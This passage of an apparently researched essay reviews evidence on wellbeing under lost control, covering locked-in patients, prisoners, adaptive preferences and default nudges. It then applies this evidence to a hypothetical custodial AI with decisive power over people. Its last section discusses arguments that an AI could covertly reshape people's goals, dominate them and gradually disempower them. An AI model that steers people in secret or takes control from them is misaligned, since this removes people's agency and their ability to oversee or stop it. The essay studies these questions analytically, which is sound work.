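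The kind of loss matters too. Poole (2022), a doctoral thesis using newer British data, found that severity affected the change in satisfaction more than any other factor. The review *Life Satisfaction After Burn Injury* reports that burn patients in one study returned to their earlier satisfaction within 18 months, while those in another had not done so after 20 years. In a third, patients recovered fully unless their skin stayed sensitive to temperature. Perhaps people get used to a loss more easily when it doesn't keep causing new discomfort.

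### People with locked-in syndrome

Locked-in syndrome, usually caused by a stroke in the brainstem, leaves people conscious but almost completely paralysed and unable to speak. Some can communicate only by blinking or moving their eyes. For *A survey on self-assessed well-being* (2011), Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 168 members of a French patients' association. Patients rated their wellbeing from −5, as bad as the worst period of their lives, to +5, as good as the best period before their illness.

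Of the 65 patients whose answers the researchers could use, 47 (72%) gave a rating of 0 or higher, which counted as happy. The median was +3 in this group and −4 among the other 18. But 77 people had not replied and 26 had left out important answers. The share of all 168 who were happy could therefore lie anywhere between two extremes:

if everyone missing was unhappy: 47 / 168 = 28%

if everyone missing was happy: (47 + 103) / 168 = 89%

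The true figure is probably below 72%, because patients who left out answers had less education and more pain than those who completed the questionnaire. Patients also needed helpers to pass on their answers, and may not have wanted to seem unhappy in front of them.

Only about half of the happy patients wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, which is hard to reconcile with their ratings. But only 4 of the 59 patients who answered a question about euthanasia wanted it. Patients who had recovered some speech were more likely to be happy. Speech lets people ask for things and refuse them, so control may still matter to people who can do very little. But speech also makes it easier to enjoy company, which could also explain the link.

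Patients who had lived with locked-in syndrome for longer were happier. They may have adapted, or unhappy patients may have died sooner. *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues, 2015) followed the same people for six years, which should help to separate these explanations. Of the 30 who gave a rating both times, 21 were at least as satisfied as before. These 30 were only 15% of the 197 people the researchers had originally written to, so the study shows that some people can stay content for years with extreme disability, but not how many do.

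### Prisoners over time

*Physical activity and sedentary behavior profiles among prisoners in an open prison* (Kraft, Gröben and Wicker, 2025) surveyed 128 young men in a German prison that lets inmates out for work, education and family visits. Their life satisfaction averaged 5.81 on a 0-to-10 scale, compared with 6.72 in the general population. On 1-to-5 scales, their positive feelings averaged 3.00, compared with 3.19 in the general population, and their negative feelings averaged 2.06, compared with 1.85.

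The gaps in positive and negative feelings look much smaller than the gap in satisfaction mostly because their scales are shorter. In standard deviations, the prisoners were 0.33 below the population in satisfaction, 0.25 below it in positive feelings and 0.28 above it in negative ones. They also tended to agree that they were in charge of their living situation (4.8 on a 1-to-7 scale), which means many had kept some perceived control. Kraft and colleagues questioned them only once, after an average of about ten months in prison. Without ratings from before prison, we cannot tell whether the men had recovered, had never become much less satisfied, or had been dissatisfied all along.

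Men serving life sentences lose their autonomy for much longer. Hulley, Crewe and Wright, in *Re-examining the problems of long-term imprisonment*, surveyed 294 men in England who had received a life sentence by the age of 25 and had to serve at least 15 years. The men rated how often they had each of 39 problems and how hard it was to deal with. Multiplying the two ratings gives a severity score from 0 to 25. The table shows average scores for men at different points in their minimum term.

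| Problem | First sixth | Middle third | Last third | Past the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing somebody | 19.6 | 17.6 | 17.1 | 10.2 |
| Following other people's rules and orders | 16.5 | 13.5 | 15.1 | 11.7 |
| Feeling no control over one's life | 12.2 | 9.3 | 9.5 | 8.3 |

Men who had served longer generally reported less severe problems, but having to follow rules and orders was still among the worst problems for men in the last third of their minimum term. The differences between stages in the two problems about control could be due to chance. The lowest scores came from only 20 men, who were past their minimum term. Men at the start of their sentences were also far more likely than this group to be serving at least 20 years and to deny their guilt, so the comparison may be weak evidence of how any one man changes.

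Earlier researchers took such results as a sign that prisoners learn to cope. Hulley and colleagues suspect that coping changes the men. Several said in interviews that they had become colder or stopped trusting people, and one man's visitors told him he was "just existing". Such men might report missing people less because they no longer get close to anyone.

Surveys in prison can also miss those who cope worst. About 200 of roughly 1,000 people who met the study's criteria had been moved to a psychiatric hospital during their sentence. Follow-up studies also lose people when prisoners are released. *Changes in health-related quality of life following imprisonment in 92 women* (Plugge, Douglas and Fitzpatrick, 2011) began with 505 women in English prisons, but only 92 remained in the study after three months. Prisoners who are still inside usually have longer sentences, so their wellbeing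 may change differently. In *Life-Term Imprisonment From Young Adulthood*, Crewe, Hulley and Wright (2024) avoided much of this loss by also tracing people after release, and re-interviewed 120 of their 146 original participants.

### One rating, three explanations

Suppose a woman rates her life 7 out of 10. After a stroke she moves into a home where staff run her affairs, and her rating falls to 4. Two years later it is 7 again. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that she judges her life by averaging how well she can run her own affairs and how good her relationships are:

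before the stroke: (7 + 7) / 2 = 7

after the move: (1 + 7) / 2 = 4

Her life may really have improved. If staff have let her make some decisions again, raising the first score to 4, and she has made close friends, raising the second to 10, the average is 7.

Alternatively, her standard may have changed. Her life would still be a 4 by her old standard, but she now compares herself with frailer residents and calls it a 7. Oswald and Powdthavee imagine someone who feels like "a happy 7, bearing in mind that I am disabled".

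She may also have changed her idea of a good life. If she no longer cares who runs her affairs and judges her life by her relationships alone, she rates it 7 even though neither score has changed. Some prisoners seem to change in this way. The Prison Reform Trust's *New report reveals why hope and meaning are vital* describes long-term prisoners who found fulfilment in family, education, faith and helping others.

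Rousseau and colleagues suggest that changes in standards and values, which researchers call response shift, may explain why locked-in patients' ratings did not follow their physical health. The table shows how researchers could tell the three explanations apart in the woman's case. It assumes that a changed standard adds three points to everything she rates.

| Test | Life improved | Standard changed | Idea of a good life changed |
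|---|---|---|---|
| How she now rates her life before the stroke | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| How she now rates her first months in the home | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| How she rates a fictional person with good friends but no say | As she did before | Higher | Higher |
| How she rates a fictional person with a say but no friends | As she did before | Higher | Lower |
| Whether she would take her old life back | Could go either way | Yes | Has little reason to |
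| Sleep and symptoms of distress | Better | No better | Uncertain |

None of these tests is reliable alone. Retrospective ratings depend on memory, and Bruno and colleagues cite evidence that paraplegic people remember their past as happier than other people remember theirs. Such a bias would produce the same ratings as a changed standard. The fictional cases, known as reference vignettes, work only if she also rated them before her stroke and judges strangers by the standard she applies to herself. She might refuse to go home because she has lost confidence, as long-stay patients may, even if she would be happier there.

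Normal hormone levels would not prove that losing control had done no harm, because stress hormones in the rat experiments rose as much with control as without it. Symptoms are more informative than hormones. Oswald and Powdthavee found that disabled people also partly recovered on a questionnaire about psychiatric distress, and a changed standard explains that recovery less easily. They also argue that disabled people cannot have fundamentally changed their standard, because their satisfaction stayed below its old level. A smaller change could still account for some of the recovery.

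### Sour grapes and small mercies

In a fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences, which people form without noticing because the alternatives are out of reach. Elster contrasts them with deliberate changes of character, such as a monk training himself to want little. The fox stopped wanting the grapes only because it could not reach them, so its preference is a poor reason for keeping them out of reach. Similarly, a prison governor could not justify locked doors by pointing out that prisoners no longer want to go out.

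The economist Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting poverty or subjection learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so their contentment hides how deprived they are. Sen's best-known evidence is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although Sen thought the women were probably in worse condition. The widows may have expected less of their health or felt less free to complain to an interviewer.

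The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that such cases show we need a standard of welfare that does not depend on what people have learned to want. She proposed a list of things everyone should be able to do and be, which includes control over one's environment through political participation and rights to property and work. By this standard, a person without power is deprived of something important even if she is content with her life.

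Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), is more cautious about judging people from outside. Khader considers a preference suspect if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, arose in bad conditions, and would probably change if she had better conditions and a chance to reflect. Khader denies that people with such preferences have usually lost the ability to think for themselves. A woman who gives most of her food to her husband may know exactly how this harms her, but depend on his goodwill for her home. Khader would discuss the problem with her and improve her options rather than overrule her.

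This approach makes the dispute partly testable. Most of the long-stay patients who left London's psychiatric hospitals preferred their freer homes and wanted to stay there. If some had been content in hospital, their later preference would be a reason to doubt that that contentment showed what was best for them. But if people who had tried both still chose the restricted life, that would be strong evidence that their contentment with it was a good guide to what was best for them.

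### The case for believing people

Discounting what people say about their own lives is paternalistic, and outsiders often misjudge those lives. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reports that patients' quality of life is better than carers and relatives assume. Such mistakes can be fatal if a doctor decides that a patient would rather die. Bruno and colleagues recommend telling newly locked-in patients that they have a considerable chance of being happy again, and waiting until their wellbeing is stable before acting on a request to die.

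The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that appeals to adaptive preferences can be circular. If we distrust disabled people's contentment only because we assume that disability is bad for them, their testimony can never count against the assumption. People with power have also adapted to their circumstances, so someone who has always run her own affairs may overestimate how much she would miss doing so. Similarly, healthy people underestimate the quality of life with locked-in syndrome.

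One can accept this argument about disability and still be wary when people under someone else's power report contentment. Unlike a stroke, a husband, governor or guardian may benefit from people's contentment, punish their complaints or keep them from learning about alternatives. These possibilities are a reason to check the reports more carefully, with private interviews and real chances to leave, but they do not show that the contentment is false.

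### Pleasure, desire and objective goods

Even with perfect measurements, people would still disagree about what welfare is. For example, they might disagree about whether a woman is doing well if she has no power over her affairs but feels cheerful most of the day and no longer wants to change anything.

According to hedonism, welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering, so she is doing well. Power matters only if it affects how she feels. A hedonist should still care why her rating recovered, because she could be rating bad days more highly by a changed standard, or her days might have become pleasant because her idea of a good life changed.

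Desire theories define welfare as getting what one wants. If she still wanted to run her own affairs, lacking that power would make her worse off, even if she were cheerful or falsely believed she had it. Since she has stopped wanting it, she loses nothing on the simplest version of the theory. Other versions count only the desires she would have if she were well informed and had experienced the alternatives, or give some weight to what she wanted in the past. She may be badly off on these versions, but someone has to work out what she would want and could easily substitute their own wishes for hers.

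Objective list theories hold that some things are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. If autonomy or control is on the list, a person who is happy without it still lacks a real good. She could have a better life than a powerful but lonely person, because the list usually also includes friendship, knowledge and pleasure. The main objection is that it seems odd to call something good for her if she would not care about it even after trying it and thinking it over. Defenders reply that people can be wrong about their own good, and that a life in which others decide everything is a clear example. Psychologists cannot settle this disagreement by finding that she is happy, because both sides already accept that.

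## Hidden steering, open steering and the feeling of choice

Most of the people described so far, such as prisoners and nursing home residents, knew that they had lost control. But people can also make choices and feel free while someone else largely decides what they will choose. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of contentment is real welfare, but psychologists can test whether people who are steered this way still feel autonomous, and what happens if they discover the steering.

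Suppose a care home wants its residents to eat more vegetables. It could take everything else off the menu, which every resident would notice. Or it could hand out menu cards with the vegetable dish already ticked. That dish is then the default, which residents get unless they tick another. This changes the choice architecture, which is the arrangement of options, defaults and information that steers decisions without forbidding any option. Researchers call this kind of influence a nudge.

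### How the feeling of choice can outlast control

Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, sold one-dollar lottery tickets to office workers. Some picked their own ticket, and the seller picked for the rest. When Langer later asked what price they would sell their tickets for, those who had picked their own wanted $8.67 on average and the others $1.96. Picking a ticket did not change its chance of winning, so Langer concluded that people feel they have some control over chance events when they have made a choice. However, the tickets had pictures of football players, so some people may have picked one they liked.

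People also enjoy choosing for its own sake. In *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, Leotti and Delgado (2011) scanned people's brains while they saw symbols showing whether they could choose between two keys or had to press a particular one. Choosing did not change their expected winnings. Yet people preferred the symbol for a choice, and brain regions involved in reward were more active when it appeared. Someone who wanted to keep people happy without giving them power could therefore offer them many choices that don't matter.

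People do not always notice when they fail to get what they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, showed 120 people pairs of photographed faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People detected at most about a quarter of these swaps, and often gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. The faces belonged to strangers and the choice had no consequences, so people would probably notice a swap much more often if they cared about the result.

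The sense of agency is the feeling of causing one's own actions and their effects. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) describes two main explanations for it. In the first, the brain predicts what a movement will do and compares the prediction with what the person then perceives. If they match, the person feels that she caused the result. In the second, people compare the result with what they were consciously thinking beforehand. Wegner and Wheatley (1999) tested the second explanation by having two people move a computer cursor together over pictures of small objects. One of them secretly worked for the researchers and sometimes forced the cursor to stop at a particular object. The other person was more likely to feel that she had meant to stop there if she had heard the object's name a few seconds earlier.

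Both explanations imply that a person who gets what she intended will usually feel that she brought it about, even if someone else ensured the outcome. Mitelut and colleagues argue that this feeling normally tracks real causes well enough, but that the process producing it would not alert people if another agent had shaped their goals. Their argument is theoretical, and most of the experiments behind it concern single movements lasting seconds. Feeling in control of a movement is different from feeling in control of one's life, and a person can have the first feeling without the second.

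When people notice that they are being steered, they can feel reactance, an urge to restore a freedom that someone has threatened or removed. They may become angry, do the opposite of what the other person wants, value the forbidden option more or think worse of whoever restricted them. The philosopher Luc Bovens therefore suspected that defaults "typically work best in the dark". If he was right, being honest with people about steering them makes it less likely to succeed.

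### Defaults with and without disclosure

In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) tested this with more than 700 university alumni and newspaper readers, who filled in a practice version of a form telling doctors how to treat them near death. For five treatments, such as a feeding tube, the form had either the life-prolonging answer or the comfort answer already ticked, chosen at random. Some people learned about these defaults before they started, and the others after they had finished. Everyone then filled in a blank form.

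| When people learned of the default | Chose comfort when comfort was ticked | Chose comfort when prolonging life was ticked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet | 46.9% | 30.2% | 16.7 points |
| Before choosing | 50.7% | 41.2% | 9.5 points |
| After choosing, on the blank form | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11.0 points |

Loewenstein and colleagues emphasise that the default still influenced choices when it was disclosed. This is striking because the warning also said that other people had received the opposite default, so nobody had reason to treat the ticked answers as advice. But the effect was about two fifths smaller among people who were warned, and it remained significant for only one individual treatment, dialysis. Defaults also had no effect on whether people wanted comfort or a longer life, a broader question on which most had firm views. The choices were hypothetical, and the participants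 were unusually well educated.

In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, Bruns, Kantorowicz-Reznichenko and colleagues gave 214 students in Rotterdam 10 euros each and asked how much they would give to a climate fund. The students were in five groups, four of which saw a button for giving 8 euros that they could press or ignore.

| What students saw | Average gift in euros |
|---|---|
| No default | 1.67 |
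| Default without explanation | 3.24 |
| Default, with a note that it might influence them | 2.49 |
| Default, with a note that it was meant to raise gifts | 2.92 |
| Default, with both notes | 2.85 |

The four default groups did not differ significantly, and the notes did not make students angrier or more likely to see the default as a threat to their freedom. Students prone to reactance did not respond differently either. However, each group had only about 40 students. A rough 95% interval for the effect of the note about influence runs from a 0.5 euro increase in gifts to a 2.0 euro decrease, and a 2.0 euro decrease would more than cancel what the default had added. The experiment therefore can't rule out that telling people about the default's influence removes its effect.

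*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 117 results from 23 publications and found that people complied more when researchers disclosed a nudge, but disclosure had no effect on how people perceived the nudge. People may take a default as a recommendation. *Nudgeability* supports this with experiments in which a default selection of university courses influenced students more when they knew that the administration had set it. The paper also notes that people may be more aware of defaults than researchers have assumed.

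The extra compliance may not be real, though. It disappeared when Bruns and colleagues included only studies that also had a group without any nudge. Another review, Michaelsen's *Transparency and nudging* (2024), points out that the researchers were usually the ones doing the nudging, often to get participants to answer extra questions unpaid. Online participants depend on researchers to approve and pay for their work, so a note explaining what the researchers want may sound like an instruction. In one charity experiment, disclosure reduced the share who donated some of their bonus from 62% to 50%. Nearly all the studies took place online or in laboratories. *Defaults at Work*, a 2025 field experiment on standing desks, notes that nobody had studied disclosure in a real workplace.

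Telling people who wrote a message may matter just as little. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policy. Labels attributing the arguments to an AI or a human expert did not change how persuasive they were, although most people believed the labels.

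### Felt autonomy under a default

Three psychologists at Utrecht University measured how people feel about their choices, which compliance alone does not show. In a five-minute online survey, they asked people whether they would do a longer version without extra pay. For some, the longer version was already selected. Participants then rated statements such as "I feel that my choice is definitely an expression of myself" from 1 to 5.

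In one experiment in *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings* (Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder, 2021), 61% of people agreed to a longer survey when it was the default, compared with 45% when there was no default. Felt autonomy and satisfaction with the choice did not differ. A larger experiment with 1,322 people compared those who made the choice with those who only imagined making it. People who imagined it expected to feel less autonomous if the default came with an explanation (3.69, compared with 3.90 without a default). People who made the choice felt no less autonomous with the default, whether or not it was explained. *And How Would That Make You Feel?*, an earlier set of studies, also found that people expected defaults to reduce their autonomy, but did not expect this from being told what most others chose.

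People may therefore overestimate how much steering would bother them, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys that ask how they would feel in a managed life. But the larger experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Its default did not significantly change what people chose, so the results cannot show how people feel when steering works.

Even a successful default leaves most people's choices as they were. In the experiment where it worked, it changed the choices of roughly 16 people in every 100. If those 16 had each felt half a point less autonomous, the group's average would have fallen by only 0.08 points:

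0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08

Groups of about 150 people are too small to detect such a difference reliably. Researchers also cannot tell which 16 people would have chosen differently, so they cannot compare those 16 with the rest.

Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2020), in *The influence of nudge transparency on the experience of autonomy*, had earlier tested two kinds of disclosure with 905 people. Participants felt high autonomy and little pressure whether or not the researchers disclosed the default. In the later experiments, people who felt more pressure felt less autonomous (r of about −0.25), as self-determination theory predicts. Defaults may leave autonomy intact because they seldom feel like pressure, but all of these choices concerned only five minutes of a participant's time.

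### Four ways to steer people

Steering can be open or hidden. People may or may not be able to refuse open steering, and they may or may not discover hidden steering. The care home could use any of these arrangements.

| Arrangement | In the care home |
|---|---|
| Open, with a way out | A note explains why the vegetable dish is ticked, and residents can tick another |
| Open, without a way out | The menu says that the kitchen now serves only vegetables |
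| Hidden, never discovered | The kitchen makes the other dishes bland on purpose, and residents believe they prefer vegetables |
| Hidden, later discovered | A cook tells the residents after a year |

Open steering that lets people opt out has the most evidence behind it, and most of that evidence is reassuring. People can also opt out when they care enough. *The effects of default nudges on promoting approval of welfare cuts* describes an experiment in which office employees turned the heating back up after a large cut in the thermostats' default temperature. Reactance may even help people use their freedom. Chew (2023), a conference poster, reports that people felt more reactance when they learned of a medical default that went against their wishes, and that those who felt more of it were more interested in learning how to put their wishes in writing. The option to opt out is less useful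 to people who are too frail or confused to use it, and the online experiments did not test such people.

People may lose some of their sense of agency when they have no choice. In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) had pairs of women take turns pressing keys that could give the other a painful shock or take her money. Each press also produced a tone. People usually judge the delay between an action and its effect to be shorter when they act voluntarily, so the delay they report is an indirect measure of their sense of agency. The women reported longer delays when the experimenter ordered them to press a particular key than when they chose for themselves.

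But people do not always resent a restriction they can't escape. Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told people about a plan to lower speed limits. Those told it would definitely become law judged it more favourably than a comparison group, while those told it might still fail judged it less favourably. An arrangement that looks permanent could therefore provoke less resentment than one people still hope to overturn. The experiment measured only first reactions, and acceptance may not last. Many long-serving prisoners still named following other people's rules among their worst problems, though prison is far harsher than a speed limit.

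Almost all the evidence on steering that people never discover comes from short experiments. People who faced an undisclosed default felt as autonomous as others, and students who had a button they never used coped with noise as well as students who really controlled it. But people can notice a default without being told about it. In one study that Michaelsen cites, 71% of students did, and most of them recognised it as an attempt to influence them. Disclosure also often fails. In several studies, only about half of participants or fewer could say what the notice had told them. As a result, many experiments have compared groups that both partly knew about the steering.

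There is hardly any evidence on how years of undiscovered steering affect people. Researchers could not ethically steer someone's life in secret for that long, and nobody can survey people affected by steering that no one has discovered. Self-determination theory and research on the sense of agency both suggest that people would continue to feel autonomous as long as their choices seemed to work. They could still suffer from the results. For example, residents who never suspect the kitchen of steering them would feel free when they order but enjoy fewer of their meals.

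Discovering the steering can damage trust. Michaelsen reports two experiments in which people thought worse of whoever had set a default if they learned about it only after choosing, but generally not if they were told beforehand. Discovery does not necessarily undo the steering. About two thirds of the default's effect remained when Loewenstein's participants filled in the blank form. The people in these experiments learned within minutes that someone had influenced a minor or imaginary decision. Someone who learned that others had steered her choice of job, home and friends for years might doubt all her earlier choices, but no experiment has tested anything close to this.

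Research on AI persuasion has largely neglected such reactions. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most of it measures whether people change their minds and leaves aside whether they consider the method legitimate. Their reactions matter because secrets are hard to keep for a lifetime. If people have a 2% chance of discovering hidden steering in any one year, the chance that they discover it within 30 years is:

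1 − 0.98³⁰ = 45%

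## How far the findings extend to people managed by AI

No population has yet lived under an AI with decisive power over it, so predictions about such a life have to draw on evidence from people who lost control to other people. Writers disagree about why losing control to an AI would be bad, and some doubt that it would be. Research on wellbeing can test some of their claims, but it can't settle those about freedom or the distant future.

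### Why a friendly AI might still be bad for people

Mitelut and colleagues argue that wellbeing requires agency, which they define as having valuable goals to choose from in the future and the means to reach them. They propose scoring a person's agency by adding up the value of the goals open to her, with a penalty whenever an action makes one of those goals less valuable or harder to reach. For example, a man could become a teacher, a carpenter or a musician, and each prospect is worth 5 points, or 15 in total. An AI then arranges his life so that music is worth 12 points and the other two careers are worth 2 each. The plain total rises to 16, so the AI seems to have helped him. But if the penalty halves the value of every goal that got worse, his score falls below 15:

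12 + (0.5 × 2) + (0.5 × 2) = 14

Mitelut and colleagues think an AI could deplete people's agency even if it faithfully served their intentions. It could satisfy people by giving them what they want, but also by changing what they want to something simpler and easier to satisfy. In their simulations, an AI drastically changed simulated people's goals even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulations show that this can happen in a simple model, but not how likely it is among real people.

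Their claim about wellbeing is weaker than it sounds. They count only goals that promote wellbeing, so losing agency reduces a person's prospects of wellbeing almost by definition. This leaves open whether she would feel any worse. They even accept that people might be better off with an AI that chose their goals for them than with one that pursued the goals they chose themselves. They consider the objection that giving up power for safety is natural, as when single cells became parts of larger organisms. They reply by asking who would have the right to decide this for everyone, and whether handing over nearly all agency could ever be safe. These are good questions, but neither is about whether people would be unhappy.

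In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that, if people were lucky, computers might keep them as pets. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that nobody should want this, even from a kind owner. Sparrow uses the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of domination, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices as it pleases, whether or not it ever does. An AI that interfered only for people's good would still dominate them unless they could contest its decisions and ultimately stop it. Citizens can overthrow a government, but a superintelligent AI could presumably defeat any attempt to stop it, so it would dominate people even if it never wanted to harm them.

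Someone can be unfree in this sense and still be content. But Sparrow also claims that living at a superior's mercy is "psychologically demanding". People would find it harder to plan while worrying about how the AI would respond, and they would try to please it. Sparrow compares them to women and employees whose lives someone else can disrupt on a whim. Many of those people have seen such power used badly, which may be why they fear it.

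Being under someone's power may be less stressful if they rarely use it or use it predictably. In the British trial, doctors' power to recall patients to hospital had no clear effect on the patients' quality of life. In Schulz's retirement home experiment, knowing the schedule of visits seemed to help residents about as much as setting it. If these results apply to AI, people would worry much less about an AI whose behaviour they could predict.

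*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on the consequences of losing power. It argues that economies and states serve people's interests partly because they depend on people. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of America's GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. If AI did most of the work, a government could fund itself with taxes from AI companies and would have little reason to give its citizens a say. Competition would push firms and governments to replace people, so this could happen without any AI seizing power.

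Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a situation in which people remain rich, perhaps thanks to a universal basic income, but make a shrinking share of the economy's decisions. Their quality of life need not fall. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet their basic needs. If relative disempowerment leads to absolute disempowerment, surveys of wellbeing could be reassuring until it was too late to prevent this.

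### Why life might still go well

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, imagines a "post-instrumental" world, where people's efforts serve no practical purpose because machines do everything better. According to Hammerton's (2024) review, also titled *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom considers the loss of jobs a fairly superficial problem that a culture could solve by teaching people to enjoy art, nature, games and conversation. Finding a purpose would be harder if even exercise and study were pointless, because tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept and an AI could put knowledge directly into their brains.

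Bostrom is still optimistic because he thinks people's lives could be full of pleasure and beauty, and an AI could set them absorbing challenges, which he calls artificial purpose. He suggests that loving and appreciating what is good may be enough for a meaningful life, though some philosophers think such a life has to produce something of value. Hammerton objects that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend his view against its rivals or show how much pleasure would make up for a lack of meaning.

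The refugee employment trial gives some support to both Bostrom and the sceptics. A job that researchers had invented improved the workers' mental health, but the workers had reason to think it was useful. People in Bostrom's world would know that nobody needed the results of their challenges, unless the AI deceived them. Many people enjoy chess and mountain climbing even though nobody needs the results, but usually someone needs these people in other parts of their lives.

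Bostrom's optimism is also about losing useful work, not about losing control. People with no useful work could still vote on how the machines should run their society. So even if he is right, it does not follow that people could live well without control.

Bostrom expects human nature to become fully malleable. If an AI could remove people's need for autonomy, studies of people who have that need would no longer predict how the altered people would feel. The question would then be whether the contentment produced by altering them was good for them, which is an extreme form of the problem of adaptive preferences.

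### Evidence on collective control

Most research on control concerns individuals, so it does not show how people would feel if an AI took over government but left their daily lives alone. The best-known evidence on groups comes from First Nations, who are Indigenous peoples in Canada. *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge Against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (Chandler and Lalonde, 1998) compared suicide among people aged 15 to 24 in 196 communities in British Columbia. Some had regained a large measure of self-government, and others had gained control of particular services or made early legal claims to their traditional land.

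The table shows yearly youth suicides per 100,000 between 1987 and 1992.

| What the community had | Rate in communities with it | Rate in communities without it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 18.2 | 121.0 |
| Early land claims | 86.8 | 147.3 |
| Control of health services | 89.0 | 125.1 |
| Control of police and fire services | 99.0 | 123.7 |
| Buildings for cultural activities | 99.4 | 128.7 |

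Communities that ran their own schools also had fewer suicides. The youth suicide rate was 137.5 in communities with none of the six features and zero in those with all six.

The difference for self-government is enormous, but it depends on very few deaths. Only 2,201 of the 17,902 young people lived in self-governing communities. The published rates imply that about 2 of the 97 suicides occurred there. If suicide had been equally common everywhere, the expected number would have been:

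97 × 2,201 / 17,902 = 12

A gap between 2 and 12 would be unlikely to arise by chance if each death were independent. But in later data, about 90% of suicides occurred in 12% of the communities, so a cluster of deaths in one self-governing community could have removed much of the difference.

Chandler and Lalonde found the same general pattern in 1993–2000. Poverty did not explain it, since a combined measure of income sources, employment, education and housing had almost no relation to suicide (r = 0.11). But self-government never occurred without at least one of the other features, and all but two self-governing communities had all five. Its effect therefore cannot be separated from theirs. Communities with fewer family crises and stronger leadership may also find it easier to win self-government, and Chandler and Lalonde accept that the link may not be causal.

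They also interpret their results as evidence about culture. They theorize that young people are at risk when they can't see themselves as the same person over time, and that a culture with a past and a future helps them do so. *Cultural continuity, traditional Indigenous language, and diabetes in Alberta First Nations* points out that the features they chose may measure local self-determination as well as culture. Self-determination and culture were hard to separate for most of these communities, because governments had suppressed their languages and religions and taken over the upbringing of their children. An AI that governed people respectfully and left their culture alone would do much less damage, so the suicide rates are a poor guide to its effects.

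Switzerland allows a milder comparison because its 26 cantons, or states, give citizens different powers to propose laws, block them and veto spending. In *Happiness, Economy and Institutions*, Frey and Stutzer (2000) scored these powers from 1 to 6 and compared the scores with the life satisfaction of more than 6,000 residents, who averaged 8.2 out of 10. People in cantons with more direct democracy were more satisfied, even after adjustment for income, employment, education, family and type of community. Frey and Stutzer suggested that governments there did more of what citizens wanted, and that people also valued taking part.

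Later researchers could not confirm this. Sousa-Poza, Dorn and colleagues (2008), in *Direct Democracy and Life Satisfaction Revisited*, used newer data and found no robust relation once they accounted for language. Language matters because German-speaking and French-speaking residents may differ in their satisfaction, or in how they answer questions about it, for reasons unrelated to referendums. Stadelmann-Steffen and Vatter (2012), in *Does Satisfaction with Democracy Really Increase Happiness?*, also found very little evidence that direct democracy makes people happier.

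In an interview with Swissinfo, Stadelmann-Steffen explained that the effect on happiness disappears when the analysis includes satisfaction with democracy. This doesn't necessarily count against the effect. If referendums make people happier by making them more satisfied with their democracy, adjusting for that satisfaction would hide a real benefit. The result of Sousa-Poza and colleagues is harder to discount.

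The Swiss studies still provide little evidence about losing self-government altogether, because every canton has an elected parliament. People who care little about being able to call a referendum on a new road may still care a great deal about being able to remove their rulers. So there is no good evidence on whether losing collective control would by itself make people unhappy.

### How the scenario differs from the evidence

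The table compares the people in the research with people in the custodial AI scenario. The last column shows whether each difference should make losing control more or less harmful.

| Property | People in the research | People under a custodial AI | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversity | Often shock, illness, poverty or violence | Little, though grief would remain | Less |
| Quality of care | Often hurried or harsh | Excellent | Less |
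| Stigma | Lower standing than people outside | Everyone in the same position | Probably less |
| Consent | From willing monks to prisoners | Some willing, some opposed | Varies between people |
| Exit | Often some hope of release or discharge | Probably none | Uncertain |
| Being needed | Often lost, but some kept useful work | No practical need for anyone | More |
| Knowledge of the arrangement | Nearly always knew | Might not know | Less, unless they found out |
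| Earlier freedom | Most adults had once run their own lives | Only the first generation | Uncertain |

Life under a kind AI would differ greatly from life in an asylum or prison in adversity, care and stigma. Such an AI could remove most of the factors that Barton associated with apathy in mental hospitals, including idleness and isolation. Applying the outcomes of asylums or prisons directly to people managed by a kind AI would therefore greatly exaggerate the harm.

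It is less clear whether the findings on stigma extend to people managed by AI. Nobody would look down on a neighbour for being under the AI's control if everyone were. But if Sparrow is right, people would still feel inferior to the AI. They might feel this less if no human were in a better position, since people mostly compare themselves with other people.

However, people managed by AI might fare worse than the people studied because they would be less needed. Most lottery winners kept their jobs, and many long-stay patients worked in hospital kitchens or workshops, but under a custodial AI no one's work would make a practical difference. People could still matter to one another as friends and parents, though this would help less if they preferred the AI's company. In the refugee trial, men in particular felt more valuable to their families when they worked, which suggests that affection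 alone may not be enough for everyone.

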